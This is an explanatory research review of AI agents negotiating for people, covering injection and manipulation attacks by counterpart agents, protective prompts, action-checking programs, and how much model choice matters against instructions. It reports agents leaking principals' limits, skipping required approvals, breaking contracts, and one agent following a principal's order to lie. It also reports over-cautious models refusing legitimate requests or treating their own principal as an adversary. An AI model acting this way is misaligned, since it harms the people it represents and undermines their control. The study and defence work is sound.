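| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% | 43.4% |

A request for a final offer is very close to a negotiator's normal task. The counterpart also gets several tries, since each side sent about five messages in the average chair negotiation. The agents in these tests were using software tools rather than bargaining, so the exact rates won't carry over to negotiation, but the gap between the two kinds of injection probably will.

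New models don't always resist exploitation better than their predecessors. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* describes an example from Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, but found that this training contributed to dishonest behavior. It removed the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

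### Leaks without injection

Models have had more trouble with requests that merely sound reasonable. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) includes 864 attacks in conversations between a user's assistant and an agent selling travel, real estate or insurance. In one of them, the real estate agent asks about the user's retirement plans, supposedly to find homes that suit an active lifestyle. Depending on the model, attempts to extract private information succeeded 37% to 88% of the time, and attempts to make the assistant act against the user's wishes succeeded 2% to 60% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked private information in 73% of the privacy attacks but acted against the user's wishes in only about 11% of the others.

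GPT-5 leaked in 85% of the privacy attacks that Gomaa and colleagues ran in *ConVerse*. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, it was in a group of three models that leaked in only 3% of conversations. Part of the difference is that these models refused so often that they also failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67% of conversations. Another likely reason is that the principal's briefing in that study named the facts to keep secret. In *ConVerse*, private details were scattered through the user's emails and records, and the assistant had to work out which ones to share. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast is a good reason for principals to spell out what is private.

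### What principals can write

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* also tested a prompt with seven rules for protecting the principal. Several apply directly to bargaining:

- The agent should treat the other side's credentials and claims of urgency as negotiating tactics.
- It should decline to answer without naming what it is withholding, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is one.
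- Its public offers should stay strictly inside the private limit and never land on it.
- If the principal has authorized a fallback concession, the agent should hold it in reserve and keep its maximum secret.

The rules had mixed results. One model, Qwen3-32B, failed in 12% of cases with the rules and 25% without them. The rules made no clear difference across the nine models that already handled most requests sensibly, and they made the three over-cautious models worse. Agents given the rules sometimes mistook their own principal for the adversary and refused to help. Labeling each message with its sender reduced these refusals from 9 to 3 in 12 test conversations.

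Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, found no benefit from writing the policy into a selling agent's prompt. The agents had a price floor of $90 and faced 50 hostile buyers, some of whom used prompt injection while others begged, threatened or asked for bank details. The agents broke a rule in 94% of negotiations without any controls and in 98% with the policy in their prompt. These buyers were much more aggressive than most counterparts, so the result doesn't mean that instructions are useless in ordinary sales.

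Principals can also withhold information from their agents, since an agent can't reveal a limit it was never given. Someone who would sell her chair for $45 could give the agent a floor of $60 and have it ask her before going lower. She might lose some deals if she was slow to answer.

### What they can build around the agent

Shi and colleagues also tested a program that checked each action before it took effect. In their main test with GPT-5.4, it reduced the share of negotiations with a violation from 88% to 0%. They don't report results for the injecting buyers separately, and the violations include bad prices and unauthorized refunds as well as leaks. The program replaced forbidden actions with permitted ones and completed 94% of negotiations, while a version that only blocked forbidden actions was equally safe but completed 62%.

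The replacement rule can itself reveal the seller's private limit. If the agent proposes $85 and the floor is $90, the program changes the offer to $90. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer who worked this out could refuse to pay more than that. A safer program would raise the offer to somewhat above the floor.

Other software can filter what passes between the agents. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) tested one filter that removes unnecessary detail from the user's data before the assistant sees it, and another that strips persuasive language from the other agent's messages. Privacy attacks succeeded 88.51% of the time with neither filter, 29.33% with the first alone, 20.67% with the second alone and 7.77% with both. The filters did not make the assistants less useful in the paper's planning tasks. Filtering might hurt a negotiator more, because the wording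 of a message can hint at how much the other side will concede.

Even an agent that never mentions its limit can reveal it through its offers. If a seller asks for $100, then $90, then $85, each step is half the one before, and the prices are heading for $80. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes adding randomness to the offers to hide the pattern. The method uses differential privacy, which requires that for any two similar budgets A and B, and any set S of possible offer sequences,

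P(S given budget A) ≤ e^ε × P(S given budget B) + δ

When ε and δ are small, the agent makes much the same offers under either budget, so an observer can't easily tell which one it has. The method reduced an observer's accuracy in guessing the budget by 43% to 50%, and 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded. The guarantee is strongest for budgets that are close together, so it would hide the difference between $3,000 and $3,100 for an insurance policy much better than the difference between $3,000 and $6,000.

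## How often are instructions vague or contradictory, and what does the agent do then?

No one seems to have published a count of how many human-written negotiation prompts are vague or contradictory. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 451 prompts over the two rounds of the MIT competition but scored them only for warmth and dominance. Imas and colleagues found significant differences in how well people instruct agents. However, a poor result doesn't show whether the instructions were contradictory, incomplete, or clear but bad.

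Faults are easy to find in the six prompts that Vaccaro and colleagues published. They chose those prompts to illustrate styles and tactics, so we can't infer much from them about how common faults are in the other prompts.

It should now be possible to count the vague or contradictory instructions, because the researchers promised to release every prompt and transcript once a journal accepted their paper. The hard part would be deciding which instructions qualify. *Beyond Single Models* (2025), a study of how language models detect ambiguous requests, avoids this problem by creating the ambiguity deliberately. A program takes a clear instruction about colored blocks and bowls and replaces "block" with a vaguer word such as "thing", so that study's researchers know in advance which version is ambiguous.

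Negotiation prompts are usually clear about which object is for sale but unclear about how firm to be and for how long. Two careful readers could even disagree about whether "be firm" is vague. A prompt could be counted as vague if two reasonable readings of it lead to different replies to the same offer.

### Faults in the published prompts

The Inject+Voss prompt has conflicting rules about when to accept. If the other side reveals its three offers, the agent must accept the best one, but the prompt's last line allows it to accept an offer only after hearing exactly the same offer five times in a row. In the published chair sale, the buyer named $120 once and the agent accepted immediately.

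The two rules are compatible if the five-times rule applies only when the trick fails. But the agent could then hardly ever make a deal after a failed trick, because each side sends only about five messages in an average chair negotiation. Inject+Voss still came second in value claimed, with impasses counted as zero. Either the trick worked on many opponents, the talks ran much longer than average, or the model often accepted without waiting for five repetitions.

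Therapist 2.0's two main goals, building rapport and extracting every drop of value, clash. For most of the published chair sale this caused no trouble, since the agent could be kind in its wording and greedy in its prices. The goals collided when the buyer asked whether the seller would take $125 as a final offer. An agent that really put rapport first would have said yes. This one asked for $128 and then settled at $126, which raised the seller's gain from $85 to $86. If refusing $125 could have ended the talks, the extra dollar was worth it only if the chance of that was below

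1 / 86 ≈ 1.2%

Loser's prompt is ambiguous because the worst possible negotiator could be one who gets a terrible price, one who ruins every deal or one who offends everybody. The model was stubborn, which left the seller no worse off than if she had gone straight to the store. Giving the chair away would have cost her $40, so stubbornness wasn't the worst strategy by the competition's own measure, value claimed.

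Other prompts were poorly suited to the negotiations they were used in. NegoMate's writer left blanks for the item's description and initial price, and nobody filled them in. The prompt also gave the role as "buyer or seller", although the final included landlords, tenants and the two sides of a job contract. Mr. Nice Guy's scheme for buying tables was useless in a chair sale.

Neither mismatch did visible harm. The organizers' text already contained the facts of the case, and NegoMate's notes correctly identified the agent as the seller of a used chair. Mr. Nice Guy's writer had put the table scheme under a heading that allowed it "if and only if appropriate", and the agent never brought it up in the published sale. A model can often fill a blank from the surrounding text, but a wrong number is more dangerous because there is no sign that it needs replacing.

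### What a model does with such text

A model that receives conflicting instructions could follow the latest one, follow the most specific one, or blend them. If the instructions are unclear or don't cover a situation, it could use its default behavior or ask the principal.

In the MIT transcripts, Inject+Voss accepted $120 even though the five-times rule comes last in its prompt, so the model wasn't simply following the latest instruction. It may have treated the rule about revealed offers as a specific exception, or it may have been inclined to accept a good offer anyway. Therapist 2.0 combined its goals, using one to set the tone and the other to set the price. There is only one published conversation per agent, so it's impossible to know whether the same model would resolve the same conflict the same way twice.

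*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) provides a cleaner test of what agents do when a principal changes her mind. Liu had 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, negotiate refunds, bills, rents and private sales for a simulated principal. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened her limit on the third turn. Of the agreements the agents reached after that, 13% met the old limit but not the new one, and about 2% met neither.

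The models therefore mostly followed the newer instruction, although some of their deals may have satisfied both limits by luck. This conflict was also easy to resolve because the order of events showed which limit counted, whereas two rules in the same prompt give no such signal.

When instructions leave gaps, the model's habits matter more, especially the openness and eagerness to agree that *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* traces such weaknesses to training that rewards fluent and agreeable text, whereas bargaining requires a model to pursue one goal over many rounds and stick to hard numbers. The paper cites experiments by Davidson and colleagues in which models failed to keep their goals consistent between rounds.

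Models don't always fill gaps in their instructions by being nice, however. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents acted as customers and suppliers in settings such as hotel cleaning, and were told simply to maximize their utility, meaning their own payoff. This leaves open whether an agent may break a contract. The agents did not reliably keep their contracts or naturally negotiate terms for unexpected events.

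The researchers then added guidance to the prompts. Breaches fell most when the prompts forbade agents to break a contract unilaterally or told them the parties would deal with each other again, but the agents' payoffs fell too. With both a prohibition and institutional incentives, customers earned close to the paper's baseline and suppliers earned well below it, because much of the models' earlier advantage had come from breaking contracts. Gemini 3.6 Flash still did well as a customer, but only because it kept breaking them.

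An agent told to "get me as much as you can" may therefore break promises in its principal's name. If the principal forbids this, she should expect a smaller payoff, at least in a single deal.

The remaining possibility is to ask the principal. Liu's simulated principal gave each agent two numbers. If v is the value of an offer, r the lowest value she would ever accept, and a the value the agent could accept by itself, then

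accept if v ≥ a

ask first if r ≤ v < a

refuse if v < r

Someone selling a chair might set a at $80 and r at $60. Her agent could accept $85 but would have to ask her about $70 and reject $55. Asking used up one of the agent's ten turns but carried no other penalty.

Even so, the models skipped a required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, by accepting an offer in the middle range or sending a protected document. These agents had been explicitly told to ask, so an agent whose vague prompt doesn't tell it to ask will probably do so even less often.

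### Clear limits that agents break

An agent can go wrong even when its instructions aren't vague. The table gives the share of negotiations in which Liu's models failed in each way, and the median is across all 17 models.

| What the agent did | Best model | Median | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to terms worse than the principal's limit | 1% | 3% | 26% |
| Skipped a required approval | 2% | 12% | 23% |
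| Told the other side the limit | 2% | 33% | 80% |

Most models were much better at keeping to a limit than at keeping it secret. In one negotiation over an internet bill, an agent running on Gemma-4-26B-A4B asked for a credit of $165 and added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The deal closed at $145, so the agent obeyed its client's limit but got her the worst result she had said she would accept.

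Liu estimated the price of such a sentence by attaching one to the agents' first messages. To compare different cases, the benchmark measures the principal's surplus as

surplus = (v − r) / (v* − r)

where v* is the best value that a faithful agent could reach. A deal exactly at the limit scores 0 and the best available deal scores 1. In negotiations that ended in a deal with and without the added sentence, and where the agent had not revealed the limit by itself, the sentence lowered the score by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for another. This is close to a worst case, since Liu programmed the other side to exploit any limit it learned. Current language models often fail to do so.

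A completed deal is also poor evidence that the agent followed its instructions. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. A principal who sees only the final price would miss most breaches of confidentiality.

These rates probably overstate the problem for leading models. The model that broke limits most often was small, with only 0.8 billion parameters, and Liu switched off extended thinking in the models that offered it. In the supply-contract experiment covered earlier, flagship models never accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties.

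Stronger models still make such mistakes in other settings. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a sale between two agents running on Claude Sonnet 5. The item cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer, so any price in between would have benefited both. Each agent knew its own figure and that a profitable price existed. The seller opened at 70 and the buyer answered with 32. The agents had a limit of four messages. The talks ended in a losing trade, which a safeguard outside the models blocked, so neither gained anything.

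In 11 of these mistakes, the model concluded in its written reasoning that it should reject the offer, then accepted it anyway. In two others, it wrongly described the offer as profitable. Clearer instructions might have helped with the two miscalculations, but in the other 11 cases the model had already reached the right conclusion.

Consumer purchases carry the same risk. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu (2025) had buying and selling agents haggle over real products and warned that such agents might overspend or make unreasonable deals for people who relied on them.

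### When the developer's rules get in the way

Developers also train models to follow certain rules, including rules about honesty, and a principal's orders may conflict with them. The Art of the Deal is a clear test case because its writer ordered the agent to lie. In the published chair negotiation, the agent didn't make up deadlines or rival buyers, but it falsely claimed that the buyer wouldn't find a better deal elsewhere, when the store charged $120 and the agent was asking for $150. It also called an offer laughable and issued an ultimatum.

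Training in honesty could explain why the agent used the insults but left out most of the lies. GPT-4o-mini's poor bargaining could explain it equally well, since the same agent volunteered that the store would pay $40. One transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A developer's choices, such as Anthropic's changes to the training of Claude Opus 4.8, can affect every principal, whatever instructions she writes. If training has made a model less willing to bargain hard, a principal who wants a hard bargainer can't fully undo that with a prompt.

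Developers are still working out what these rules should be. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reported in October that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. Agents might negotiate prices, customer-service disputes and salaries, according to the article, which draws on a Financial Times report. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, gives the example of two agents haggling over a used bicycle without consulting the owner.

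Lawyers are a sensible group to ask, since they have to push for a client while respecting limits on how they treat everyone else. Liu similarly derives five duties for negotiating agents from American agency law: loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candor and diligence. Liu's duty of candor forbids false factual claims on the principal's behalf. By that standard, an agent selling a chair may refuse to reveal its principal's lowest price but may not invent another buyer, even if the principal tells it to.

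The principal may not notice when a developer's rule overrides her instructions. An agent that won't bluff can leave out the bluff she asked for, and its messages will look normal. She could ask the agent before the negotiation which of her instructions it would not follow, but its answer may not match what it does later.

### Ranking goals and adding rules

The simplest remedy for conflicting goals is to state which one takes priority. NegoMate had to rank its objectives, but its victory doesn't show how much the ranking helped. The contract experiment is better evidence because it compared the same task with and without an explicit rule, and the rule substantially reduced the behavior it prohibited.

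Exact priorities don't guarantee a good deal, though. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a base price and a numerical weight for every other term, such as lease length or delivery speed. These instructions were far more precise than anything in the MIT prompts, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards deals with a high joint value. The agents often failed to find out the other side's priorities or to trade one term for another.

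Adding more rules has had disappointing results. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu tested several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and measured how often it reached the right outcome without breaching a duty. A checklist of the agent's duties made no clear difference. Protective instructions from an earlier loyalty benchmark lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points, because the model became so cautious that its deal rate fell from 59% to 26%. A program that blocked unauthorized actions prevented nearly all the unauthorized agreements, but it didn't check the agent's messages, so it couldn't stop the agent from revealing secrets.

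The checklist result may not apply to stronger models, which can handle longer instructions. But it suggests that a principal should fix a specific conflict in her prompt before adding general warnings about loyalty.

### Asking the principal

Questions like those Claude asked participants before Project Deal can fill gaps that the principal hasn't noticed. Anthropic says one aim of the experiment was to learn whether agents could figure out what people want and make deals they would be happy with.

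An interviewer can also ask about conflicts between goals. "If the buyer's final offer is $55, should I take it or lose the sale?" forces a choice, so it is more useful than asking whether someone wants a good price and a friendly tone, to which nearly everyone will say yes. Part of this work could be automated. In *Beyond Single Models*, several models debate whether an instruction is ambiguous and propose a clarifying question. The study's instructions concern blocks and bowls, so a version for negotiation would still need to recognize conflicts between aims.

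Asking questions during the negotiation can also help. Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that asked for approval whenever an offer fell in the middle range, kept its limit secret, and escalated when the other side refused to move. It succeeded in 92% of the test scenarios, compared with 75% for the best language model. The comparison favors the agent, because Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios were built, but it shows that the instructions could be followed.

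Consulting the principal more often doesn't always improve their results. In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people played trading games with three kinds of AI help available. An advisor and a coach left the final decision to the player. A delegate chose and made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not veto it. People preferred the advisor, but groups gained the most when delegates were available. Liu's two-number scheme is a sensible compromise because the agent handles routine offers and the principal decides the doubtful ones.

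### Trial runs

Practice negotiations can expose faults that are hard to see on the page. Someone testing Inject+Voss's rules with the trick removed would soon discover that the agent had almost no way to accept an offer. Rare failures are harder to find. If a fault appears in a share f of negotiations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − f)^n

An agent that breaks its limit 3% of the time, like Liu's median model, has only a 26% chance of doing so at least once in ten trial runs, but a 95% chance in a hundred. Running a hundred negotiations costs very little, but reading them takes time, so it makes sense for a program to check the prices and approvals and for a person to read only the conversations it flags.

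The choice of opponent also matters, because a prompt may work against a friendly buyer without its instructions ever coming into conflict. The tester should include a buyer who makes a low final offer, one who repeats the same price every time, and one who asks directly for the seller's limit.

Testing doesn't make everyone equally good at writing instructions. In the experiment by Imas and colleagues, people could test their agents as often as they liked, yet who wrote the instructions still mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. Trial runs show a writer what her agent does, but she still has to recognize which parts are mistakes. The MIT entrants, on average, responded to practice and feedback by making their prompts colder.

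## How much do instructions matter beside the choice of model?

In the two marketplace experiments that Anthropic ran with its own employees, the choice of model made more difference than the way people told their agents to bargain, though how much more is uncertain. The second experiment also suggests that an agent's knowledge of what its principal wants can matter more than bargaining skill. We can't compare the effects of model and instructions using the MIT competition, because all its agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

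### Four copies of one market

In Project Deal, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. The company gave each person a budget of $100. The agents' system prompts came from interviews that took less than ten minutes. The agents traded on the company's messaging platform, where a program called on them in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They could not consult the employees they represented, and nobody could intervene.

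The same market ran four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead, and nobody knew that the models differed. In one of the all-Opus runs, the deals were real, and people brought the goods to the office and exchanged them afterward. Agents in that run listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Across all four runs, the mean price was $20.05 and the median was $12.

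Participants completed about two more deals when Opus, the stronger model, represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or 12% to 13% of the mean price. In the most striking case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65, a gap ten times the average effect.

Anthropic cautions that completed deals are not a random sample, so the price estimates could be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. That would still benefit the principal, but some of the advantage would have come from searching rather than haggling.

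Few participants could have guessed which model they had. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. People who can't tell a good agent from a weak one will also struggle to tell whether changing their instructions helped.

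### What aggressive instructions achieved

Participants wanted very different tactics. One wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", while another told his agent to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Anthropic had Claude read every interview and mark whether the person had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once the researchers accounted for this, the gap shrank to $0.95. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others. Neither price difference was statistically significant, and neither was the effect on the chance of a sale.

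An effect that isn't significant could still be large, so the range of plausible values matters. The footnotes to the study give p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero. They can be converted into approximate ranges:

standard error ≈ size of estimate / z

95% interval ≈ estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

Here z is the number of standard errors from zero that corresponds to the p-value. For aggressive buyers, a p-value of 0.778 gives a z of 0.28, so the standard error is about $2.

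| Outcome | What differed | Estimate | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | Opus seller | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 |
| Chance of a sale | Aggressive seller | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −7.7 to +18.1 |
| Selling price | Opus seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.26 to +$5.10 |
| Selling price | Aggressive seller | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.76 to +$2.66 |
| Price paid | Opus buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.42 to −$0.48 |
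| Price paid | Aggressive buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.33 to +$4.45 |

The results for aggressive buyers are compatible with a saving of more than $3, which would be larger than the saving from Opus. The model and the instructions have almost the same estimated effect on the chance of a sale. Assuming the estimates are independent, the model's effect on price is larger than that of the instructions by $1.73 for sellers (standard error $1.51) and $3.01 for buyers (standard error $2.23). Neither difference is significant. Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered "much more". The price estimates suggest this, but the data are too noisy to establish it.

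One reason for the noise is that the two comparisons have different designs. The researchers assigned models at random, and many people had both, so they could compare the same person, and often the same item, under each model. Participants wrote their own instructions, so any comparison of aggressive and gentle bargainers also compares different people selling different things.

The adjustment for asking prices also needs care, since an asking price is an instruction too. If a seller tells her agent to ask for $75 instead of $50 and gets $6 more as a result, her instruction worked. But people who asked for aggressive bargaining may simply have owned more expensive things. Selling the same items again at higher asking prices would have separated the two explanations. (The footnote on the $0.95 estimate adds some confusion by describing the outcome as a fraction of the gap between the asking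 price and the minimum price, while giving the result in dollars.)

Opening prices may explain part of Opus's advantage. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer negotiate the price down to $35. A principal who knew what rubies sell for could have told Haiku to start at $60.

Anthropic thinks the agents didn't ignore their instructions, because Claude was sometimes very good at following them. One participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept this up from its first listing to its last deal. But an agent can follow its instructions well without bargaining well. When the cowboy agent went looking for a bike, it announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller suggested $75, the cowboy countered with $55, and they agreed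 on $65.

### Trading books with better and worse instructions

Researchers have to assign instructions to agents to separate the effects of the instructions from those of the people who give them. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) did this in a market for books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Agents then pitched and swapped the books on an open trading floor. Afterward, the researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the agents' negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

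These reruns are better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal because the people and the books stayed the same each time, so the owners' personalities and asking prices could not distort the result. The result still depends on which models and instructions the researchers tried.

The experiment also measured how well the agents knew their principals. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's own ranking agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got about 27 right, while tossing a coin would get 22 or 23. Statisticians often express such agreement as Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

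tau = 2 × 0.61 − 1 = 0.22

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, give figures for the cost of this ignorance. On their own rankings, the 201 participants ended with an average score of 0.55, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise knowledge of their preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall:

0.85 × (0.89 − 0.55) ≈ 0.29

By this accounting, agents that knew their principals' tastes perfectly would have reached about 0.84, and everything else, including better trading, could have added only about 0.05.

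Instructions on how to haggle mattered less than the choice of model, but a description of what the principal wants could have mattered more than anything else in the experiment. Only the principal can supply details such as which books they have already read, though a stronger model may draw out more of them with better questions or make better guesses from the answers.

In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but a sentence in the interview saying that he had this snowboard would have prevented the purchase.

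### Capability, provider and patience

*Project Deal* compared two models from one company. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate 9,840 supply contracts. In each one, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knows how strong demand will be. The experiment separates the effects of how capable a model is, which company made it and how the principal configures it.

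Model capability mostly affected how much the two sides gained together. Before any deduction for delay, flagship models captured 98.9% of the possible joint profit, and the weakest group captured 91.0%. By the paper's estimate, capability accounts for about 66% of the variation in efficiency that the experiment's design produced.

The company that made the model better predicted who got the profit. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the profit was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. A model that favors buyers is a poor choice for a seller, however capable it is. Against flagship models from the other companies, the Qwen flagship kept only 27% of the profit as a seller, while Google's kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

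By comparison, using a weaker model from the same company could reduce a negotiator's share of the profit only slightly. A GPT-5.2 buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller got 37.9% of the profit, and replacing the buyer with the much smaller GPT-5-mini reduced this to 35.2%. Opus's advantage over Haiku in Project Deal may not predict what happens when the two sides use different companies' models.

Yet the prompt had the largest influence on the split. Each agent's prompt included a discount factor, which specifies how much of a deal's value remains after each round of delay. Of the variation in the split produced by the experiment's design, 90% came from these discount factors and the other 10% from capability, the strength of the buyer's demand and who made the first offer.

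A discount factor is a much stronger kind of instruction than "negotiate hard" because it changes the payoff the agent is trying to maximize. This may explain why the result looks like the opposite of Anthropic's. Both agents also knew both sides' numbers, so an impatient agent's counterpart knew it was in a hurry. In an ordinary sale, the other side would have to guess.

The principal can give her agent a number that doesn't match her real situation. Someone who is selling a chair and has to clear her flat by Friday can tell her agent that she has all month. The agent will then hold out longer, which gets her a better price if the buyer gives way but loses the sale if the buyer finds another chair. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats this number as a free choice that can raise the principal's real profit, though the best setting depends on her role and on the model.

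The 90% also depends on how widely the researchers varied the patience settings. For a factor with a straight-line effect,

share of variation = (effect per unit)² × (variance of the settings) / (total variance)

No single percentage can describe how much prompts matter in general, because it depends on how different the tested settings and models are. Spreading the settings twice as far apart multiplies the percentage's numerator by four, and the same is true of models. Opus and Haiku were at opposite ends of one company's range, and the choice of model would probably have explained less in a comparison of two leading models.

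Market rules can also change the value of a better model. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, Claude agents traded contracts on whether datasets would be released, and a monitor supplied evidence. When the market paid the monitor only for new evidence, principals with Claude Sonnet earned 12.5 more per episode than those with the smaller Claude Haiku. When it paid for every report, including repeats, the advantage fell to 2.9, with a margin of error of 3.9. The simulation had only six runs with Claude agents and involved no haggling.

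### When the same car comes with different playbooks

Imas and colleagues' findings come closest to contradicting Anthropic's, because the outcomes of their car negotiations depended heavily on who wrote the agents' instructions. The outcomes also varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated over the same car themselves.

Randomness in the models' wording would produce some of that variation even if every playbook were identical. To check, the researchers had each agent face different counterparties, and the differences between authors persisted. Imas and colleagues report that using better models made "not much of a difference", which seems to refer to how much outcomes vary between principals. That would be unsurprising if both sides had the better model, since neither would gain an advantage.

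Anthropic acknowledges a tension between this experiment and Project Deal. Differences in what people wrote explain much of it. Participants in the car experiment could practice a single task, and a strategic playbook for it could set an opening offer and a rule for each concession. The Project Deal interviews had to cover everything a person might buy or sell, which left little room for tactics.

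Everyone in the car experiment also had the same car and the same pair of outside options. In Project Deal, the goods differed, which made the instructions hard to compare.

### One chair and 392 chairs

The MIT competition gives the cleanest measure of how much a whole prompt can matter, because the agents used the same model and differed only in their prompts. In the chair exercise, counting impasses as zero, the best agent gained an average of $49.13 per negotiation, about five times the worst agent's $9.80.

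Most of the prompts performed similarly, however, and a few were exceptionally good or bad. The agents' averages had a standard deviation of only about $4.60 around a mean of $27.64. If they had followed a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 197 would have been roughly $40 and $15, closer to the mean than the actual extremes.

Single negotiations varied far more, with a standard deviation of about $31. Even identical prompts would have produced slightly different averages over 392 negotiations, so this chance variation has to come off first:

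variance due to the prompt ≈ 4.6² − 31² / 392 = 21.2 − 2.5 = 18.7

share of one negotiation's variance ≈ 18.7 / 31² ≈ 0.02

An agent's own prompt thus accounts for about 2% of the variance in a single chair negotiation. Much of the rest comes from whether the two sides agree at all. With a 68% deal rate and an average gain of $40 per deal, that alone contributes

0.68 × 0.32 × 40² ≈ 348

or 36% of the total. The role, the opponent's prompt and chance affect both whether there is a deal and how the two sides split the $80.

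Over 392 negotiations, most of the chance variation averages out. The variance between the agents' averages is 21.2, of which 18.7, or about 88%, is due to the prompts. Two agents picked at random would typically differ by about $5 per chair in the long run. In a single sale, the better of the two would come out ahead only about 55% of the time, if we ignore ties and treat the gains as normally distributed. A company with thousands of suppliers therefore has much more to gain from careful wording than someone selling one chair.

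The participants in Project Deal were much more like the woman with one chair. The real market had 186 deals among 69 people, so each person took part in five or six on average. Effects as small as those in the MIT competition would be almost impossible to notice at that scale.

The 2% is much lower than the 16.9% of variation that writers' characteristics explained in the car experiment, but the two percentages aren't comparable enough to rank the experiments. The car agents made offers in a fixed sequence of rounds, which leaves less to chance than an open conversation does, and their writers knew what the agents would be negotiating. If Imas and colleagues averaged each agent's results over several counterparties before calculating their figure, that would have removed more chance variation.

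A principal also cannot control the agent on the other side, and sometimes that agent matters most. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent held some money and another tried to get it. Over 1,049 games among 15 agents, which agent held the money explained about half the variance in how much was transferred, while which agent requested it explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Rewriting the requester's appeal led to equivalent outcomes.

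That game left little room for wording to make a difference, because every dollar the holder gave up was a pure loss and the requester was not allowed to deceive. In a chair sale, both sides gain from a deal, so a better message can help them reach one. Still, the result suggests that polishing an appeal does little to persuade an agent that has no reason to agree.

### Putting prompts and models on one scale

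The MIT and Project Deal results hardly conflict when roughly converted to the same scale. In completed chair sales, each extra point of dominance was associated with about $0.08 more for the agent, so 50 points was associated with $4, or 5% of the $80 at stake. If the gains at stake in a typical Project Deal sale were about as large as its $20 price, 5% would be $1, close to the extra $0.95 that aggressive sellers got.

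The match is this close partly by luck, since the interval runs from −$0.76 to $2.66. But an effect of the size seen at MIT would have produced a statistically insignificant result in Project Deal, as was found. Anthropic would have needed about six times as much data to detect a $1 effect four times out of five.

By the same conversion, the model effect of an extra $2.68 on a $20 sale, or 13%, would be worth about $10.70 on the chair. A change in dominance could not match that, since it would have to be more than 130 points on a 100-point scale. Changing the whole prompt could, since the best MIT agent was $21.50 above the average, though very few others can have been as much as $10.70 above it. The interval for the model effect is also wide, from about $1 to $20 on this scale. Upgrading from a company's smallest model to its largest probably helps more than changing the agent's tone, and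 about as much as replacing an average prompt with one of the best.

Small samples are the best explanation for why aggressive instructions showed no effect in Project Deal, and short instructions are probably the next best. The MIT prompts had dominance scores from 0 to 100 and were up to a thousand words long. Project Deal labeled instructions only as aggressive or not, based on part of a ten-minute chat, and the real difference between the two groups may have been much less than 50 points on the MIT scale.

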